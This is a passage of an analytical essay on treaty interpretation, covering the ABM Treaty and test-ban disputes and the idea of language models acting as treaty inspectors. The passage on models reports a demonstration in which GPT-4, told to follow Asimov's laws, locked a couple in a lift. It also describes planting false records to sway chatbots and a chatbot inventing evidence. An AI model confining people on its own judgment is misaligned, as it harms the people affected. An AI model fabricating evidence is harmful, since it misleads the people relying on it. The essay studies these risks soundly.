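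Studying the record did not settle the disagreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy* reports that Senator Pete Wilson spent six hours with the record and concluded that American negotiators had sought the traditional reading, failed to get it, and then told the Senate they had succeeded. Senator Sam Nunn studied the same record and reached the opposite conclusion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says*. Another senator wrote in The New York Review of Books that using the record as evidence had "resolved nothing".

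Under the Vienna rules, the parties' practice should have been considered first, but Sofaer didn't finish studying it until almost two years after the announcement. From 1972 to 1985, the United States had planned its tests around the traditional reading and described it to Congress in annual statements. In 1976 Karpov remarked that "currently" suited the ABM Treaty because the treaty had no end date, a remark that makes sense only if the definition was meant to cover later inventions. In June 1985, four months before McFarlane's broadcast, the chief of the Soviet General Staff wrote in Pravda that the treaty banned testing such weapons in space. This record is stronger evidence than the negotiators' notes because both governments had acted on the traditional reading before they had a reason to argue about it.

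### What the Senate had agreed to

An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and the Senate approved this one in 1972 by 88 votes to 2. Many senators objected that they had consented to the treaty as officials explained it to them, and that the administration was substituting a different one. Sofaer told them in March 1987 that the Senate consents "to the treaty that was made, irrespective of the explanations" it receives. He later accepted that an explanation could bind a president if senators had generally understood it, officials had clearly intended it and the Senate had relied on it. He thought the traditional reading met none of these conditions.

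Koplow argues that once the Senate and the president have agreed on a reading of a treaty, neither can change it alone. But that is a rule of American law, and what American officials had told senators did not bind the Soviet Union. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state also can't use its own law to excuse a breach. The treaty could therefore have had one meaning under American law and another between the two governments, and an inspector would need to know which to apply.

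Political decisions settled the dispute in practice, and no court ever ruled on it. In the White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), Reagan called the broader reading "fully justified" but kept the programme within the traditional one. Congress then refused to fund any tests in 1988 and 1989 beyond those already announced, all of which fitted the traditional reading. The Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993. According to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, the United States left the treaty in June 2002.

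An inspector with only the text could have ruled on a laser test in space, and "violation" would have been the better answer. But the inspector would have had to assume that "currently" introduces examples and that Statement D leaves Article V intact. The Reagan administration rejected both, so the inspector would have repeated the Soviet position without resolving the dispute.

### When a laser becomes a component

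Agreement on Article V would still have left the harder problem of what counted as a "component". The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a meeting in which Nitze and John Rhinelander, the legal adviser to the 1972 delegation and a critic of the new reading, agreed that this was the central issue.

The negotiators generally limited the most capable type of radar to three million watt-square metres, calculated by multiplying its average power in watts by its antenna area in square metres. A radar emitting 100,000 watts from a 30-square-metre antenna would be exactly at the limit. They set no such figure for lasers, so an inspector would have had to decide how powerful a laser must be before it can "substitute for" an interceptor missile. Nitze had discussed similar thresholds for lasers with the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, but the treaty never included them.

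The new reading also didn't clearly permit tests of kinetic kill vehicles, which destroy a missile by crashing into it and were among the weapons the administration most wanted to test. Sofaer, in *Whether a Proper Basis now Exists for Implementing the "Broad" View*, advised that many of the planned tests would be lawful only if such a vehicle was not a "missile". Weinberger, in *Requirement for a Legal Opinion on the Place of Kinetic Energy Systems*, warned that if these weapons did not use "other physical principles", both readings prohibited testing them in space.

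Officials disagreed about whether such weapons were based on new principles. In *Handling of Issues Related to SBKKVs* (January 1988), Sofaer reported that the SDI office thought they all were, while its director had told Congress that this was true of the space-based version but not the ground-based one. Nitze thought the vehicle was simply a missile. Sofaer had more information than an inspector with only the text would have had, but he was still undecided on at least one major point and concluded that the United States had to discuss the issue with the Soviet Union.

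### What counts as a nuclear explosion

The 1974 treaty on nuclear tests set a limit of 150 kilotons, and the parties argued about how to measure the yield of a test. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 instead prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but defines neither term. American negotiators thought a technical definition was unnecessary and likely to cause trouble.

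Earlier in the talks, the nuclear powers had considered permitting small explosions, with suggested limits from a few pounds of TNT to hundreds of tons. In August 1995 President Clinton endorsed a ban with no permitted yield (the "zero-yield" understanding), and negotiators adopted wording without a threshold.

Zero yield can't mean that no nuclear energy is released, because plutonium atoms split spontaneously even in storage. The United States draws the line at a self-sustaining chain reaction. Let *k* be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and one initial fission leads to a total of

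1 + *k* + *k*<sup>2</sup> + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

With *k* = 0.9, the total is ten fissions. With *k* = 1.1, the reaction grows, and the hundredth generation alone contains about 14,000 fissions. Experiments in which *k* stays below 1 are called subcritical, and the United States conducts them openly. It regards a weapons experiment in which *k* exceeds 1 as a prohibited explosion, however small.

The American line therefore depends little on how much energy is released. Releasing as much energy as a kilogram of TNT takes roughly 10<sup>17</sup> fissions, so an experiment could exceed *k* = 1 for an instant and release less energy than a firecracker. In December 2022, a fusion experiment at the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, released as much energy as about 0.75 kg of TNT, but the United States doesn't count such experiments as nuclear explosions. An inspector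 relying on the treaty's text and dictionary definitions might easily reach the opposite conclusion in both cases.

In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" not observing the zero-yield standard. The State Department made a firmer charge against Russia in 2020 and raised concerns about China. In February 2026 a US under secretary of state told diplomats in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. Russia and China deny such charges. Some American critics of the treaty have also argued that other governments might interpret its ban differently, so a test could violate the American standard but not the testing country's own.

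The treaty's monitoring organisation said one of its stations had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, on the day of the alleged Chinese test, but that it could not determine their cause from the data. Its network is designed to detect explosions of about 500 tons or more. American officials say China hid its testing by "decoupling", or setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. In favourable conditions, this can weaken the signal by a factor of about 70, so a 500-ton explosion looks like one of 7 tons.

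On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the American nuclear weapons agency, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the charges against China. Better detection could show whether a sizeable hidden explosion took place, but it would help little with an experiment that barely exceeds *k* = 1. To check that, an inspector would need instruments beside the device, and those might reveal how the weapon works.

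The treaty is also not in force. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in September 2026 that 179 states had ratified it, but it can't take effect until all 44 named states have done so. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The major nuclear powers have relied on voluntary moratoriums since the 1990s, which Kommersant described as now in doubt because of American policy. President Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would test its weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The tests this would permit depend on what those countries have done, since matching an experiment slightly above *k* = 1 is very different from matching an explosion of several hundred tons.

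An inspector given only the treaty text could confidently report a large test as a nuclear explosion. To classify a very small test, it would have to assume that *k* = 1 is the dividing line and that Russia and China accept that line. To call either test a treaty violation, it would also have to assume that the treaty already binds Russia and China.

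## Language models as readers of legal text

An inspector that has only the text of the test-ban treaty must guess which acts its parties count as violations. The parties could instead give a language model the official statements, negotiating records and later agreements that a lawyer would consult, and have it judge each case from those. Before relying on this text-reading design, two governments would want to know whether the model gives the same answer each time it is given the same case (consistency), whether its answers match those of competent lawyers (agreement with experts), and whether they match what the governments meant when they signed (fidelity). The experimental evidence so far is strongest for consistency, at least for a single model with fixed wording, and weakest for fidelity.

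A model can be consistent and agree with experts and still misinterpret what the parties to a treaty agreed to. Suppose two states sign the invented data-centre clause on the understanding that it allows repair tools, but never write this down. A model that reports every repair tool trained on attack code as a violation is consistent, and if most treaty lawyers would read the text alone the same way, it also matches expert opinion. But it is reporting tools that both states meant to allow.

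### Applying the Vienna rules

Maas and Olasunkanmi's *Treaty-Following AI*, published in December 2025, proposes AI agents that carry out a government's instructions unless doing so would break a chosen treaty. Both such an agent and an inspector have to interpret the treaty, the agent to limit its own conduct and the inspector to judge someone else's. The Vienna Convention doesn't specify who may interpret a treaty, so Maas and Olasunkanmi see no legal bar to an AI system doing so, although its readings would not bind anyone else. The table summarises what an agent would need to apply the main rules.

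| Vienna rule | What the model needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Object and purpose | Articles or a preamble that state the treaty's aims | Drafters may list limits without explaining them, which makes loopholes easier to find |
| Context | A database of related agreements | The database goes out of date when the parties sign a new one |
| Later agreement and practice | Records of how the parties have applied the treaty | Someone may plant false records |
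| Other relevant law | Treaties, custom and court rulings that bind the parties | The search can become enormous, and the rules may conflict |
| Negotiating history | Drafts and conference records | Archives are scattered or closed |

Human lawyers also struggle with missing records. The negotiating records of almost all agreements sponsored by the Council of Europe, for example, are inaccessible. States writing a new treaty could avoid this problem by keeping a shared digital archive from the start.

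Planted evidence is a greater danger. *Treaty-Following AI* quotes the legal scholars Deeks and Hollis, who warn that a model's view of international law may "turn more on the volume of that data than its origins". A thousand news articles about a treaty could then outweigh one statement by a foreign ministry, and governments would have a reason to publish misleading material for models to learn from. In 2025 researchers found that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, was producing up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence chatbots. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. That campaign spread political claims, but a state could use the same method to invent a history of how it had applied a treaty.

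Models can also produce false evidence on their own. In one early test, ChatGPT listed Australia among the states that had objected to Peru's claim to a 200-mile territorial sea, but when questioned further, it replied that it had no evidence of an objection.

The parties could restrict the model to an archive of authenticated documents. This would protect the records it retrieves, but not its training data. The parties would also have to agree on what belongs in the archive. Japan and Australia, for instance, would have disagreed about including the whaling resolutions that Japan had not supported.

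When too much law is relevant, the proposal suggests that an agent consult one other area of law at a time and stop once it finds guidance. This saves computing time, but the verdict could depend on which treaty the agent happens to read first.

Even with complete and genuine records, a treaty may have several defensible readings. A neutral judge looks for the best one, while a government's lawyers look for a defensible one that suits their client. *Treaty-Following AI* doubts that states would deploy agents that ignored their interests entirely, so two states' agents might read the same clause differently. Since a shared inspector can't favour both states, the parties could tell it to report only conduct that no defensible reading allows. But, like clearing every unclear case, this would let a state do anything for which its lawyers had an arguable case.

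The proposal's alternative is a treaty with its own rules of interpretation, which the Vienna Convention permits. The parties could define terms such as "self-replication" that have no settled meaning. They could also have agents treat the decisions of other treaty-following agents as the main evidence of practice. Each agent might make tens or hundreds of thousands of recorded decisions a year, which would be hard for a propagandist to outweigh. But an early misreading would be just as hard to correct, because each agent would find it confirmed by the others' decisions.

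A human tribunal would settle what these rules left open. It could rule on disputes as they arose and on hypothetical cases beforehand, which would give the agents a growing set of decisions to follow. States might leave the treaty if the tribunal moved too far from what they wanted.

A government could not easily check in either version that a model had followed the rules of interpretation, because the reasoning a model writes out may not be how it reached its answer. Governments would therefore have to judge the model mostly by its results.

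### Consistency

In 2024 the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman proposed "generative interpretation", which means asking a language model what disputed legal words mean. They argued that it was cheap, quick and good enough for many contract cases. The same year, the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and it answered yes.

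In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein repeated several of these experiments with small changes. One concerned a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of the marriage up to the date when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn and filed again years later. Millions of dollars depended on which filing counted, and Arbel and Hoffman had found that a model strongly favoured the second.

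| What the critics changed | Result |
|---|---|
| They used a later OpenAI model | Odds of more than 100 to 1 for the second filing became more than 2 to 1 for the first |
| They had the later model complete "the date of the ___ filing" instead of "the ___ filing" | Odds of 2 to 1 for the first filing became 5 to 1 for the second |
| They offered the two dates as options A and B | The later model almost always chose A, whichever date it stood for |

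They also put Newsom's questions to ChatGPT and got the opposite answer. He had first asked for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and random wording in the model's definition influenced its next answer. When the definition ended its list of examples with "other features", the model was three times as likely to include the trampoline as to exclude it.

These examples show that a single answer from such a model was poor evidence of what a word means. But most of these models date from 2022 to 2024, and later ones are far more capable. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions, the models' answers varied much less than people's.

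The wording of a question still affects a model's answer, though less than it used to. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, had newer models decide disputes under 145 recent contracts. They asked once whether one party should win and, in a separate session, whether the other should. The two answers were consistent about 85% of the time. In the remaining cases, the verdict depended on which party the question named. An inspector could ask a model both "Did the laboratory comply?" and "Did the laboratory commit a violation?" and refer the case to the parties if the answers conflicted. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) describes a larger check of this kind, which asked each model about 138 insurance scenarios in nine wordings each, for a total of 1,242 questions. It concludes that training on vast amounts of text is not enough to prepare a model to judge ordinary meaning.

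Two models can each be consistent and still disagree. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment with five models and 158,388 decisions. Researchers asked whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable deal if they could fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The models were giving advice, not interpreting a text, so the gap may be smaller in inspection work. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that contracts include a "choice of model" clause naming the model that will interpret them. Parties to a treaty could do the same, but negotiators would probably test each model first and hold out for one that favoured their side.

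*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, by Luxi He and colleagues, looks for ways to reduce disagreement between models over the often vague or contradictory written principles that companies use to train AI systems. In one demonstration, the researchers put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift and told it to obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. After receiving word that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, the model locked a couple in the lift to keep them safe. It later let them out on the grounds that keeping them there risked doing more harm than good.

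He and colleagues had a panel of models judge 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations, and measured the panel's disagreement as entropy. For a yes-or-no verdict, if a share *p* of the panel finds a violation, the entropy is

*H* = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub> (1 − *p*)

A panel of ten that splits five to five has an entropy of 1. A nine-to-one split gives about 0.47, and a unanimous panel gives 0.

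Two remedies each significantly reduced disagreement among the models. One was to rewrite a rule repeatedly, much as a government agency clarifies a vague statute. The other was to leave the rule unchanged but instruct every model to interpret it by the same method, such as keeping to the literal words.

Lower entropy shows only that the new wording is clear, as when a clause is rewritten until its encodings agree. Replacing "develop" in the data-centre clause with either "train or assemble" or "train but not assemble" could make the panel unanimous, but the two wordings would produce opposite verdicts on a team that connects a finished model to attack tools.

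### Agreement with experts

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran at the University of Chicago made the best-known comparisons of language models with judges. In *Judge AI* (2025), they gave GPT-4o an imaginary war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The opposite was true of the judges, while law students had behaved much like GPT-4o. They then tried prompts meant to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, but none worked.

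Their later paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), compared how GPT-5 and 61 federal judges decided which state's law applied in a case about a passenger hurt in a car accident. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were and whether the governing law was a rule or a standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

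GPT-5's perfect score measures agreement with the researchers' answer key. If the judges' decisions are used as the benchmark instead, the model disagreed with them in about half the cases. The experiment is good evidence that a model can apply settled law accurately, even when the law is a standard, but weaker evidence that it can apply a new treaty term, which has no answer key.

Posner doubts that AI will replace judges. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that models learn from published opinions, which give the official reasons for a decision but may omit the judge's actual motives. He added that law students apply the law as rigidly as the models do, and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges. Two rival states might well prefer that rigidity, since neither wants an inspector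 who sympathises with the other.

But rigidity could make the Vienna rules harder to apply. Katz and Zamir found that people balance legal rules against fairness, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking the models to predict what a judge would decide reduced this effect only a little. The Vienna rules require an interpreter to weigh a treaty's words together with its purpose. If models treat words and purpose as they treat law and justice, a phrase in the prompt could determine the outcome whenever the two conflict, as in Fuller's example of the memorial truck in the park.

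The two research teams also got different results on precedent. Posner and Saran found that it strongly influenced GPT-4o, while Katz and Zamir found that supplying precedents had little effect on any model they tested, including GPT-4o. The tasks were different, so both findings may be right. But the tribunal in *Treaty-Following AI* would be of little use if the models didn't follow its rulings, so the parties would need to test this before relying on the tribunal.

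A high score can also be misleading. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested how well GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 could forecast the US Supreme Court's decision in every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. The models were surprisingly accurate about some aspects of the decisions, but the usual measures overstated their performance. A test of an inspector could easily have the same fault. If 95 of 100 test cases involve no violation, a model that always answers "no violation" scores 95% but misses all five violations.

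The Vienna rules start from a term's ordinary meaning, so it matters whether a model agrees with the public as well as with lawyers. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, note that models' answers about what counts as a vehicle correlate with those of 2,800 English speakers in a survey. They accept for the sake of argument that models might match public usage very closely, but object that deciding whether a ban on vehicles covers a baby's pushchair is partly a choice about what the ban should do, which a survey of usage cannot settle. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that Newsom, in asking about the trampoline, assumed that there was one correct answer and that a capable model could supply it. In a treaty dispute there may be no correct answer, though critics have mostly attacked the assumption about the model.

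### Fidelity to what the parties meant

A model could give perfectly consistent readings and still measure the wrong thing. Grimmelmann and colleagues compare this to estimating the temperature of the sun by surveying people who eat breakfast cereal. They argue that no experiment could show that a model's readings are correct, because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning".

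Arbel and Hoffman took three real contracts, hid a clause in each, and asked people and models to predict what it provided from the rest of the text. In one contract, an agency had booked a rapper for a concert. The hidden clause entitled the agency to its commission even if the concert didn't take place, unless the agency's own gross negligence was to blame. Participants read that the rapper had cancelled after a fall, then chose among four answers about the commission. The other two contracts covered an injured worker's legal fees and a tea company's supply of bottles.

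| Who predicted the hidden clause | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| 465 members of the public | 55% |
| 48 lawyers and judges | 59% |
| Six language models | 88% |
| Models that saw only the contract's title | 68% |
| Models that saw a version rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |

The comparison may be unfair to the lawyers, who were filling in a long online survey rather than working for a client, but the models' lead is still large. When the models were not given the concert contract, their accuracy on questions about it fell almost to chance, so they were using the text. But they did just as well on the legal-fees contract without reading it, because its terms were typical of such agreements.

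Models could also pick the right winner without identifying the correct contract terms. In the bottle case, a follow-up question was about the price the manufacturer could charge for bottles the tea company had refused to take. Models answered the main question correctly in 84 runs, but gave the right price in none of them. In 81 of those runs, they chose the price listed at the start of the contract instead of the one in the hidden clause.

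Arbel and Hoffman then hid one clause in each of 119 commercial contracts, most filed in 2026. Six models averaged 87% accuracy. A model sorted the clauses by whether they followed the usual market or legal practice. Accuracy was about 94% for conventional clauses and 60% for unconventional ones. If half of a treaty's disputed clauses were unconventional, overall accuracy at these rates would be about 77%.

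All six models failed on the same five contracts, which accounted for about a third of their errors. Each hidden clause in these contracts reversed a usual practice. For example, one let a company pass on its licence to anyone without the owner's consent. In two of the contracts, all six models chose the same wrong answer, so a vote among them would have been unanimous but wrong.

This is the most direct evidence that models can recover what parties agreed, but it supports that conclusion mainly for familiar kinds of deal. The models scored 98% on highly standardised promissory notes but 61% on clauses about who compensates whom for losses. A treaty on AI between rival states would have few precedents and many terms its negotiators had fought over, so it would probably resemble the harder contracts.

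Arbel and Hoffman think their method could extend to treaties. Testing it on famous treaties would be difficult, because a model trained on decades of commentary about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty can reproduce a hidden article without inferring anything. For two of their six models, they could confirm that 112 of the 119 contracts appeared after training ended. Two governments could run a similar test on unpublished agreements between them, if they had enough and were willing to show them to the model.

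The method also doesn't cover gaps that the parties created on purpose. Arbel and Hoffman accept that when parties knowingly leave a disagreement unresolved, they have no shared intention for a model to recover. Arms negotiators often do this, as with the 1972 limit on "heavy" missiles, where a yes-or-no output from a model would have favored one side. Governments could add a third answer, "the parties never settled this", but the hidden-clause experiments can't show how well a model would use it, because the parties had settled every clause in the test.

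## Whether the interpreter becomes the lawmaker

A model that returns yes or no on a question the parties never settled adds something to their treaty. Benjamin Hoadly, an English bishop, described the general problem in *The nature of the kingdom, or church, of Christ*, a sermon he preached before King George I in March 1717. He said that whoever has "an absolute authority" to interpret a law is "truly the Law-giver to all intents and purposes", rather than the person who first wrote it. He thought that Christ alone made laws for the Church, and that clergy who claimed the final word on their meaning were taking Christ's place.

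The American jurist John Chipman Gray quotes the remark in *A Realist Conception of Law* to support the broader claim that a country's law consists of the rules its courts apply. Hoadly was describing an interpreter with "absolute" authority. An interpreter whom someone else can correct has less power, so it matters whether the parties to a treaty could correct an AI inspector in practice.

International lawyers usually deal with a weaker kind of power, which Venzke (2015), in *Semantic Authority, Legal Change and the Dynamics of International Law*, calls "semantic authority", the capacity to make claims about the law that others can hardly ignore. The 1949 Geneva Conventions distinguish combatants from civilians, but a lawyer can't tell from the text alone where the line falls in every war. Military advisers, courts, scholars, the Red Cross and groups such as Human Rights Watch have all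 helped to draw it, though most of them have no power to make law. Venzke's earlier book, *How Interpretation Makes International Law*, treats treaties as only the starting point of legal authority, because later interpreters can change what the words mean.

Venzke adds that this authority is strongest when nobody recognises it, since interpreters gain influence by presenting themselves as servants of the text. An AI inspector would easily gain this kind of authority, because a program that returns "violation" seems only to have run a check, whereas most people accept that a judge has opinions.

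### The argument

The case against delegating interpretation to an AI inspector has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some cases are unsettled. The accepted methods of interpretation leave at least two permissible readings, and someone has to choose one.
2. Whoever makes that choice, without being overruled, fixes the obligation in practice.
3. An AI inspector's verdicts make such choices, and nobody overrules them.
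4. The parties never agreed to those choices.
5. Delegating interpretation to an AI inspector therefore changes the agreement.

The argument moves from "the obligation in practice" in the second premise to "the agreement" in the conclusion, and the two can differ. If the police never stop anyone driving below 55 in a 50 mph zone, drivers will treat 55 as the limit, but the legal limit is still 50 and the police could start enforcing it tomorrow. A defender of AI inspectors could therefore accept all four premises and reply that delegation changes only what gets enforced. This reply is convincing while the parties can still return to the original rule, but less convincing once they have no workable way to do so.

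### Unsettled cases and permissible readings

Gray defends something close to the first premise with an example. A landowner builds a reservoir carefully, but it bursts and floods a neighbour's land. English courts made such owners pay even if they had not been careless, and American states were divided. Gray imagines that the question comes up for the first time in Utah and Nevada, where no statute, precedent or custom covers it, and that the two courts decide it in opposite ways. He thinks it absurd to say that each court discovered an existing law, with a different law on each side of the state border.

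Dworkin would reply that one of the courts may have been wrong. That doesn't help an inspector's designers much, because both courts had the same materials and nothing in them shows which one erred. *Toward a Theory of Legal Interpretation* takes the middle position that an authoritative interpreter has to find out what earlier lawmakers decided, but that the interpreter's judgment also helps determine what the law is, and sometimes changes it.

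A long dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO) shows how hard it can be to agree that a case is unsettled. WTO members may charge extra duties on "dumped" goods, which exporters sell abroad for less than they charge at home. Suppose a steel pipe costs $100 at home, and the exporter sells one in the United States for $90 and another for $110. On average there is no dumping. American officials, however, often counted the $10 shortfall on the first pipe and treated the second as zero instead of minus $10, a method known as zeroing:

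dumping margin = Σ max(0, home price − export price) / Σ export price

Here that gives 10/200, or 5%, so the importer owes a duty that simple averaging would not produce.

The WTO's anti-dumping agreement doesn't mention zeroing, and it requires panels, which hear disputes first, to accept a national authority's reading of the agreement if it is one of several permissible ones. The Appellate Body, which heard appeals from the panels, still ruled against most forms of zeroing that came before it. The agreement requires a "fair comparison" of prices, and a method that ignores the sales above the home price is arguably unfair. The United States answered that it had never agreed to give up zeroing. Each side denied that its opponent's reading was permissible, as one would expect with money at stake. Two states arguing over an AI inspector would probably do the same, so they can't rely on each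 other to identify the unsettled cases.

Language models also make choices of this kind. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* had five openly available models apply 56 rules, adapted from the principles Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, to real chatbot conversations. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to agree in more than half of the conversations. In selected conversations where a broad and a narrow reading led to opposite verdicts, every model favoured the broad reading on average across the rules, though most models favoured the narrow one for a few rules.

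These models were small by current standards, and rules such as "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit" are vaguer than most treaty clauses. Still, if two governments adopt a model that defaults to broad readings, they have in effect chosen the broad reading of many unclear words they never discussed. If the rules are written as code instead, the programmers make that choice, as Colorado's programmers did when they wrote benefit rules that no legislature had passed.

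### Who can overrule an interpreter

In *Statutory Interpretation*, a London Review of Books review of a textbook on statutes, the judge Stephen Sedley wrote that an Act of Parliament means what the courts decide it means. Parliament can repeal or amend the Act, but has no further role in interpreting it. Parties to a treaty keep such a role, because the Vienna rules require interpreters to take account of any later agreement between the parties about its meaning. The parties should therefore have more control over interpretation than Parliament does, though in practice this depends on how easily they can agree.

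WTO members tried to keep control over the meaning of their trade agreements. Under their dispute rules, rulings "cannot add to or diminish" the rights and obligations in those agreements. The members also reserved the exclusive authority to adopt official interpretations by a three-quarters majority, but they had never used it by the time the Appellate Body stopped working. By contrast, each Appellate Body report took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it.

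Venzke describes how the Appellate Body's authority grew. In 1996 it found that earlier reports create "legitimate expectations" among members and that panels should take those reports into account. Lawyers were already relying on past reports, and this gave them another reason to do so. When a panel later refused to follow its rulings on zeroing, the Appellate Body said it was "deeply concerned". Over time, lawyers came to argue about its phrases as much as the treaty's. For example, the treaty allows members to restrict trade through measures "relating to" the conservation of natural resources, but lawyers argued over whether a measure was "primarily aimed at" conservation, a phrase that isn't in the treaty and sounds like a stricter test.

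The United States accused the Appellate Body of adding obligations that members had never accepted, and it blocked the appointment of new judges, which required every member's approval. In December 2019 the number of judges fell below the three needed to hear an appeal, and it has stayed below three since. A government that loses before a panel can now prevent the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. The European Union, China and some other members agreed in 2020 to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves.

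The United States' block was a poor way to correct an interpretation. It stopped the interpreter, but it didn't reverse any of the rulings on zeroing, and it removed appeals in unrelated disputes. If a state's only power over an AI inspector were to refuse to renew the software, it might likewise have to choose between accepting a reading it disliked and losing the inspector altogether.

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) gave its members a more precise remedy by letting their trade ministers issue joint notes on the treaty's meaning that bound arbitrators. The treaty allowed foreign investors to bring claims against the United States, Canada and Mexico before arbitrators, and required each state to treat investments "in accordance with international law, including fair and equitable treatment". In April 2001 the arbitrators in *Pope & Talbot v. Canada* read the duty of fairness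 as adding to the minimum protection that customary international law gives foreigners. That July, the ministers issued a note declaring that the duty went no further than the customary minimum.

The note arrived in less than four months, but it didn't end the argument. The *Pope & Talbot* arbitrators, who still had to decide on damages, wrote in 2002 that if they had to choose, they would call the note an amendment instead of an interpretation. They then found that Canada had broken even the ministers' version of the rule. Later arbitrators accepted the note, but they still had to interpret the customary minimum, which is itself vague, and some held that it had developed a good deal since the 1920s.

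The three governments also had an unusually strong reason to agree, because investors were suing all of them and a narrow reading protected each one. When an inspector accuses one of two rival states, a narrow reading helps that state and hurts the other. The two states are more likely to agree on a reading before either knows whose laboratory it will affect.

### What a verdict adds to the law

The Appellate Body explained its interpretations at length, and lawyers could quote its reasoning. An AI inspector that returned only "violation" or "no violation" would give them no reasoning to cite, so it is less clear that its verdicts would make law.

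The International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions cover how the parties' later agreements and practice affect a treaty's meaning. Some treaties set up committees of independent experts, such as the UN Human Rights Committee, to comment on how states apply them. According to the Commission, a committee's pronouncement can prompt the parties to agree on a reading, or refer to an agreement they have already reached. But others should not presume that a state accepts the committee's reading just because it says nothing about the pronouncement. Silence about another state's practice, however, may count as acceptance "when the circumstances call for some reaction". An agreement also requires a common understanding that the parties know about and accept.

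The Commission's reasoning can also be applied to the hypothetical data-centre treaty, although the Commission wasn't writing about software. Suppose a laboratory connects finished models to attack tools without changing their weights, and the inspector reports no violation for three years.

| What the other state knows | Does its silence suggest that it accepts the narrow reading of "develop"? |
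|---|---|
| The laboratory's government has openly described the method and called it lawful | Possibly, since a state that disagreed would be expected to object |
| The inspector has published its reading of "develop", but neither government has commented | Not by itself, if the inspector is treated like an expert committee |
| The inspector has sent only the words "no violation" | No, because the state can't accept a reading it has never seen |

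A secret verdict is therefore weak evidence of what the parties agreed, even if the inspector repeats it many times. Confidentiality makes an AI inspector attractive, but it also prevents the inspector's interpretations from becoming part of the treaty by tacit consent.

In practice, though, the laboratory would hire staff and plan projects on the assumption that its method was allowed. If a new inspector then reported a violation, the laboratory's government would complain that someone had changed the rules, and many outsiders would sympathise. For Venzke, authority rests on shared expectations of this kind, which can form without formal agreement. The third premise is thus true of what the parties can do from day to day. It becomes true of their legal obligations only if the treaty makes the verdicts binding, or if the parties knowingly come to accept the readings behind them.

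The claim that the interpreter becomes the lawmaker also applies only to errors about what a rule means. Gray remarks that a man with German measles doesn't have yellow fever even if every doctor in town says he does, but if a country's judges decide that the owner of a burst reservoir must pay, that is the law. An inspector that misreads a job log is like the doctors, because the log still records what happened. An inspector that decides whether "develop" includes assembling tools around a model is closer to the judges, provided nobody can overrule it.

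### Human inspectors, consent and drift

Defenders of AI inspectors can point out that human inspectors also have to interpret rules. They decide, for example, whether an unlisted valve counts as "equipment", and nobody accuses them of rewriting the treaty when they do.

That is a fair point, and it means the argument isn't really about AI. But states often stop human inspectors from making the final decision. At the IAEA, inspectors gather the facts, and a board of 35 member states decides whether they amount to non-compliance. In November 2003 the agency reported that Iran had repeatedly failed to declare nuclear material and activities. The board didn't formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, when 22 members voted in favour, one voted against and 12 abstained. The governments kept control of the legal conclusion, but this delayed it by almost two years.

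An AI inspector that protects secrets makes it harder to separate fact-finding from legal judgment. A board can debate what a report on undeclared uranium means, but it has nothing to interpret if the inspector reports only the word "violation". The parties could instead ask the inspector for an abstract finding, such as "the laboratory assembled attack tools around a finished model". This reveals a little more about the laboratory but leaves the legal conclusion to the parties.

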